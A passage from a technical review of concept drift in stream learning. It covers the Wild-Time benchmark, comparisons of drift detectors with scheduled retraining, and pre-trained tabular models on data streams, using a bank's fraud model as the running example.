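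Researchers outside stream learning have assembled datasets in which every example has a date. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) combines five of them into six tasks. Its main protocol trains a model on all data up to a certain date, freezes it and tests it on later years. The table shows the results of ordinary training, which ignores the dates. The "earlier years" column shows results on held-out examples from the training period.

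| Task | Examples | Period | Earlier years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school portraits | over 33,000 | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 141,696 | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 270,617 | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 270,617 | 2008–2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | 63,907 | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
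| Field of a research paper from its title | 2,057,952 | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues report an average fall of 20%, but the figures in the table give a smaller average, about 15% of the earlier score. Both averages exaggerate the typical effect of drift, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial fall and chose, from several possible split dates, the one with the largest gap between earlier and later accuracy. These choices make the benchmark a demanding test for new methods.

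A fall in accuracy could also mean that the later examples are harder. To check this, Yao and colleagues trained models on data from all years and tested them on the same later examples. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91, which suggests that the data had changed. But for predicting returns to hospital, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. Newer training data did not help there, so drift may not explain the original fall.

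The dates are real but imprecise. To protect patients, the hospital records give only a three-year period, so they cover just four points in time. The research papers are dated by their latest update, and many of those counted under 2009 were probably written earlier, since the dataset has 229,161 papers for 2009 but only 56,295 for 2010. Yao and colleagues name plausible causes of change, such as fashion in the portraits and new treatments in the hospital, but do not say when any of them took effect.

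Wild-Time also has a second protocol, in which the model continues to learn. After each period t, usually a year, the evaluator updates the model and measures its accuracy R on each of the next K periods. The score is the average

(1/(|T|K)) Σ_t Σ_j R_(t,j), summed over j = t + 1, …, t + K,

where |T| is the number of periods. For satellite images K is 6, so only a sixth of the score comes from the year immediately after an update. The rest measures how well the model lasts without further updates. A bank that retrains its fraud model every week would care mainly about the next week, for which a prequential test is more suitable.

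Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including several designed for continual learning, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. On the research papers, continuing to train the latest model on each new year's data raised accuracy on later data from 45.9% to 50.3%, but on the satellite images the same method lowered it from 54.1% to 44.3%. Most results under the second protocol agreed with those under the first.

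### Trade-offs between the tests

INSECTS has a known cause of change, and OEBench and Wild-Time have a natural order, but none of these datasets has both.

A better compromise seems possible, at least for sensor data. Researchers could leave an insect trap outdoors for a year and publish every signal with the time and temperature. The signals would then be in their natural order and one major cause of change would be recorded, although an expert would still have to identify the insects.

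| Dataset | Order and dates | Cause of change | Length | Labels | Access | Main protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSECTS | chosen order, no dates | temperature, at known points | 24,150 to 905,145 | known from the container, no delay | public | continued learning |
| OEBench | natural order | mostly unrecorded | mostly 50,000 or fewer | arrive after each window | public | continued learning |
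| Bank Account Fraud | month only | unrecorded, except for inserted changes | 1,000,000 per dataset | accepted applicants only, delay unknown | public, but generated | frozen model |
| Wild-Time | mostly by year, three-year periods for hospital records | plausible but undated | about 33,000 to 2,057,952 | complete, no delay | public, with an access procedure for hospital records | frozen model, with continued learning as a second protocol |

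## Do drift-aware models beat plain retraining?

A bank can keep its fraud model up to date without detecting drift. It can reset the model at fixed intervals and let it learn from scratch on the payments that follow. Or it can retrain at fixed intervals by fitting a new model to stored payments, either all of them or only the latest. A drift detector is worth having only if it beats both schedules. If the bank compares it only with a model that never changes, it will attribute to the detector gains that any kind of updating would bring.

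### Replacing the detector with a clock

Researchers usually demonstrate a new drift detector by replacing a classifier after every alarm and treating the classifier's accuracy as a measure of the detector. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, Bifet (2017) replaced the detector with a trigger that ignores the data and fires at regular intervals. According to de Almeida and colleagues, this trigger led to better results than some of the leading detectors on Electricity and Forest Covertype. Bifet attributes this to temporal dependence in the data, and proposes that researchers stop judging detectors by classifiers alone.

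De Almeida and colleagues ran a similar test on Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble that replaces its worst tree when ADWIN signals drift. They kept the 30 Hoeffding trees and swapped ADWIN for a random trigger, so any difference in accuracy comes from the timing and number of replacements.

| Stream | With ADWIN | With a random trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| NOAA Weather | 78.1% | 78.5% |
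| Airlines | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Forest Covertype | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Poker-hand | 87.6% | 79.6% |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Moving hyperplane (artificial) | 93.3% | 89.2% |

The random trigger used whichever probability had worked best for a single Hoeffding tree. That probability was zero for NOAA Weather, Airlines and the hyperplane, so the "random" ensemble apparently never replaced a tree on those streams. On NOAA Weather and Airlines, the two recorded streams, it still did slightly better than the ensemble with a detector. ADWIN helped a good deal on Forest Covertype and Poker-hand, but the rules of poker don't change, so the gain on Poker-hand cannot come from following real drift.

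DDM, attached to a single tree, beat random restarts by about five percentage points on both artificial streams, where the drift was known. Its lead was smaller on four of the recorded streams, between 0.2 and 2.2 points, and it lost by almost six points on Poker-hand.

### What an alarm or a gain in accuracy can prove

Gower-Winter and colleagues make a more general argument against detectors, which they call the window dilemma. A detector compares windows of examples, so its result depends on the windows as well as on the stream. In their example, described earlier, the mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, but a detector that splits the recording in half measures a change of only 5. The difference is 5 wherever the split falls, because moving the split raises or lowers both averages by the same amount.

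The length of the window can determine whether a detector finds drift. Suppose the variable yields one reading per step, with a standard deviation of 1, and drifts at the same rate throughout. The two halves of a ten-step window differ by 0.5 on average, with a standard error of 0.63, so a detector would usually find nothing. The halves of the full window differ by 5, with a standard error of 0.2, so a detector would almost certainly find the drift.

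Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, because on a recorded stream nobody can check whether an alarm matches a change in the underlying process. That conclusion seems too strong, since every estimate from a sample depends on the sample, and in their own example any split of the long window reveals a change. Their argument still counts against claims about when a drift happened and how large it was.

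Their second point is that higher accuracy doesn't prove that a detector recognised drift. Researchers who cannot check the alarms often treat it as proof. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because successful detection may raise accuracy, but so may other things. A model retrained after an alarm learns the newest examples, which usually helps, and forgets the oldest, which helps only if they have become misleading. Only the forgetting requires evidence that the concept has changed, and an overall gain in accuracy doesn't show whether learning or forgetting produced it.

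If a bank wants only accuracy, a drift detector that improves it is still useful even when its alarms don't match real drift. But it has to improve accuracy more than retraining equally often on a fixed schedule would.

### Twenty-two methods on eleven streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on 11 streams from the USP repository. They paired naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees with four detectors (DDM, ADWIN, D3 and IBDD), and also reset both models on a schedule. They added three adaptive stream learners, two simple baselines, and three versions of an ordinary random forest, which learns from a stored batch of data:

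- one trains on the first 100 examples and never changes;
- one trains afresh every N examples on the latest N;
- one trains afresh every N examples on everything so far.

The ordinary forests were updated only at each retraining, while the stream learners could learn after every example. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran the two online forests, updating them only as often as the ordinary ones. The mean accuracies below are derived from their results for each stream.

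| Forest | Drift detector | Median rank of 22 | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy at equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | yes | 2 | 79.9% | 74.5% |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | no | 3 | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, retrained on all data | no | 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary, retrained on recent data | no | 4 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary, never retrained | no | 14 | 59.7% | not applicable |

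When it learned after every example, the adaptive random forest won on six streams and lost on five against the forest retrained on all data. When all four models were updated at the same intervals, one of the two retrained forests was the most accurate on each stream. With this change, the adaptive forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on Electricity and from 89.4% to 69.7% on Forest Covertype.

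The type of model mattered more than the detector. Naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees had median ranks between 9 and 16 with a detector, far behind all four forests that were kept up to date. Detectors also didn't reliably beat scheduled resets. Naive Bayes was more accurate with resets than with DDM on nine of the 11 streams, but the Hoeffding tree was more accurate with resets on only four. On most streams the resets came every 60 examples, which gives a tree hardly any time to grow a branch. For three streams, Gower-Winter and colleagues used their knowledge of the data to set the reset interval to a month or a season.

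### Does the result survive scrutiny?

The retraining intervals favour scheduled retraining over drift detection. According to the appendix, N was 50 on eight streams, 500 on the two INSECTS streams and 5,000 on Forest Covertype, although the main text gives 50 throughout. With an interval of 50, the next retraining comes on average 25 examples after a drift. In the earlier calculations, DDM, CUSUM and ADWIN needed between 105 and 195 examples to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30%, so at that interval the model would be retrained before a detector could show any benefit.

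Temporal dependence doesn't explain the success of retraining. A model scores higher on Electricity and Forest Covertype if it can learn from the latest label immediately, which the ordinary forests could not do. On the other nine streams, the forest retrained on all data averages 78.4%, while the adaptive forest averages 77.9% even when it learns after every example.

The software's default settings may have helped the ordinary forests, since they get 100 trees and the adaptive forest gets only ten. But more trees may not have changed the adaptive forest's results much. Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, ran an adaptive forest of 90 trees on four of the same streams, using different software. It averaged 81.5%, compared with 82.2% for the default forest.

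The forest that was never updated is a weak baseline because it was trained on only 100 examples, so its poor rank partly reflects a lack of data. De Almeida and colleagues trained their fixed model on the first tenth of each stream, and it still managed only 43.5% on Electricity, where a Hoeffding tree that kept learning reached 79.2%, so some form of updating is clearly worthwhile there.

The INSECTS streams are the only ones of the 11 with drift at known points, and there old data did harm.

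| Stream | Retrained on all data | Retrained on recent data | Adaptive forest | Adaptive forest, equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSECTS, abrupt | 63.2% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| INSECTS, incremental | 55.0% | 58.4% | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Forgetting old data improved the ordinary forest's score by three to seven points, without a drift detector. Keeping all past data is therefore not a safe general rule, which agrees with what Diao and colleagues found on their recorded streams. More frequent updates, however, generally raised accuracy on those streams.

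Finally, all 11 streams fit easily in memory, and retraining on everything takes much more computation as a stream grows. Retraining every N examples on a stream of n examples means processing about n²/(2N) examples in total. For Electricity, that is about 20 million, or 450 times the length of the stream. At the same interval, a stream of ten million payments would require processing about a trillion examples. If the bank received those payments over a year and retrained weekly instead, the total would be about 260 million, or 26 passes through the data, so the computation needed depends mostly on how often the bank retrains.

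### Models that read recent examples instead of retraining

Pre-trained tabular models, a newer kind of model, avoid retraining altogether. Such a model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that its developers train once on many artificial tables. To classify a new example, it takes in that example together with a set of labelled ones, called the context, and predicts the missing label. On a stream, it adapts without changing its parameters because newer examples replace older ones in the context.

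Lourenço and colleagues tested one such model, TabPFN, with a context of 1,000 examples. The latest 750 formed a short-term memory, and the other 250 were older. When the older part was full, the method dropped the oldest example of the most common class to keep rare classes represented. On seven recorded streams, TabPFN averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the adaptive random forest and 78.9% for streaming random patches, an ensemble whose trees each use only some of the features. TabPFN had the highest accuracy on all seven, but on Forest Covertype its 95.5% was less than half a point above the 95.06% that de Almeida and colleagues measured for predicting the previous example's label.

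*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* compares 16 methods on five recorded and four artificial streams. It finds that the division into two memories is unnecessary, since TabPFN did just as well with the latest 1,000 examples. With the same simple memory, TabPFN averaged 80.5%, TabICL 86.0% and TabFM 86.9%, compared with 79.1% for the adaptive random forest. TabFM has about 60 times as many parameters as the other two but scored only 0.9 points higher than TabICL, so most of the improvement over TabPFN came from better design and training, not size.

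These models adapt well without a drift detector, which fits the view that the type of model matters more than awareness of drift. But preparing a model for drift in advance also seems to help, even if nothing detects drift later. A version of TabPFN that its developers trained on artificial tables with shifting distributions averaged 83.8%, more than three points above the ordinary version of the same size, and was the best of the 16 methods on the stream with abrupt drift.

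Neither study includes an ordinary model retrained on a schedule, but a rough comparison is possible on three streams that Gower-Winter and colleagues also used. The first two columns come from their experiment and the last two from *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*.

| Stream | Forest retrained on recent data | Forest retrained on all data | TabICL | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
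| Electricity | 81.9% | 78.2% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| NOAA Weather | 72.1% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Rialto | 80.3% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

The two experiments' results for the adaptive random forest are within two points of each other, so their set-ups are probably similar. Part of the gap between TabICL and the forests comes from timing, because TabICL's context gained a new example at every step, while the forests learned only every 50 steps. Timing made little difference on NOAA Weather, where TabICL still reached 81.4% when its context changed only once every 100 examples.

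How often the context needs refreshing varies a great deal between streams. When TabICL's context was refreshed every 1,000 examples instead of after every one, its accuracy fell by one point on NOAA Weather, but from 90.6% to 71.0% on a stream of smart-meter readings, where the task is to identify which household a day's electricity use belongs to. Refreshing less often saved little computing time, about 12% on NOAA Weather at an interval of ten, because the model processes the whole context again for every prediction. Classifying ten examples together saved far more, cutting TabICL's time on the smart-meter stream from 88 to 13 milliseconds per example while lowering accuracy by 0.3 points.

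Serving these models is expensive. The paper estimates the cost of a million predictions from cloud prices in September 2026.

| Method | Time per example | Cost per million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.3 ms | $0.03 |
| Adaptive random forest | 6.3 ms | $0.67 |
| TabICL | 58 ms | $9.08 |
| TabFM | 167 ms | $26.00 |

For a bank, $26 per million payments is probably trivial compared with the cost of missed fraud. The delay could matter more, because at 167 milliseconds per payment, one graphics processor handles about six payments a second.

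Late labels hurt these models as well. On four streams, delaying labels by 1,000 examples lowered TabFM's mean accuracy from 86.9% to 75.9%. Streaming random patches fell from 79.2% to 69.2%, so TabFM stayed ahead but was no more resistant to the delay.

The window dilemma also applies here, since someone has to choose how many examples the context holds. On one artificial stream with an abrupt drift, TabFM needed 60 examples to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a context of 50, and 601 with a context of 1,000. Averaged over the period around the drift, the two sizes were about equally accurate, at 81.1% and 81.4%, because the larger context did better while the concept was stable. A rule that switched between context sizes reached 90.7%, above the 88.6% of the best fixed size. This result comes from one run on one stream, but it suggests that a pre-trained model could still benefit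 from discarding old examples at the right time.

### Where a detector can pay for itself

Khan and Sadaoui make the traditional case for detectors, that adapting only after an alarm saves memory and computing time. The saving is largest when drift is rare and each retraining needs a lot of memory or time. If fraud patterns change four times a year and the detector also raises two false alarms, a bank retrains six times a year instead of 52 under a weekly schedule.

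A detector may also react sooner than an infrequent schedule. With ten million payments a year and weekly retraining, about 96,000 payments would pass on average between a drift and the next retraining, while the detectors in the earlier calculations needed between about 100 and 2,500 labelled payments, depending on the size of the jump in errors. This advantage depends on prompt labels, because if fraud takes a month to confirm, both methods get their labels a month late. The experiments on the 11 streams hardly test detectors against infrequent retraining, since only Forest Covertype had a long retraining interval, and its runs of equal labels obscure the result.

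Scarce labels can also favour a detector, because scheduled retraining needs fresh labels every time, even when nothing has changed. A bank that pays experts to check payments could use a detector that monitors only the inputs to decide when to buy labels. It would still need to check a small sample regularly to catch drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

The bank may still want a drift alarm after nightly retraining has restored the model's accuracy, because its staff may need to investigate a new type of fraud. Gower-Winter and colleagues also see value in detection, but they think its current purpose is misplaced. They want methods that establish where and how a stream has changed, as well as when. If the bank learned that fraud had risen only among first purchases from unfamiliar shops, it could add a check for those payments the same day, before it had enough labels to retrain the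 model.
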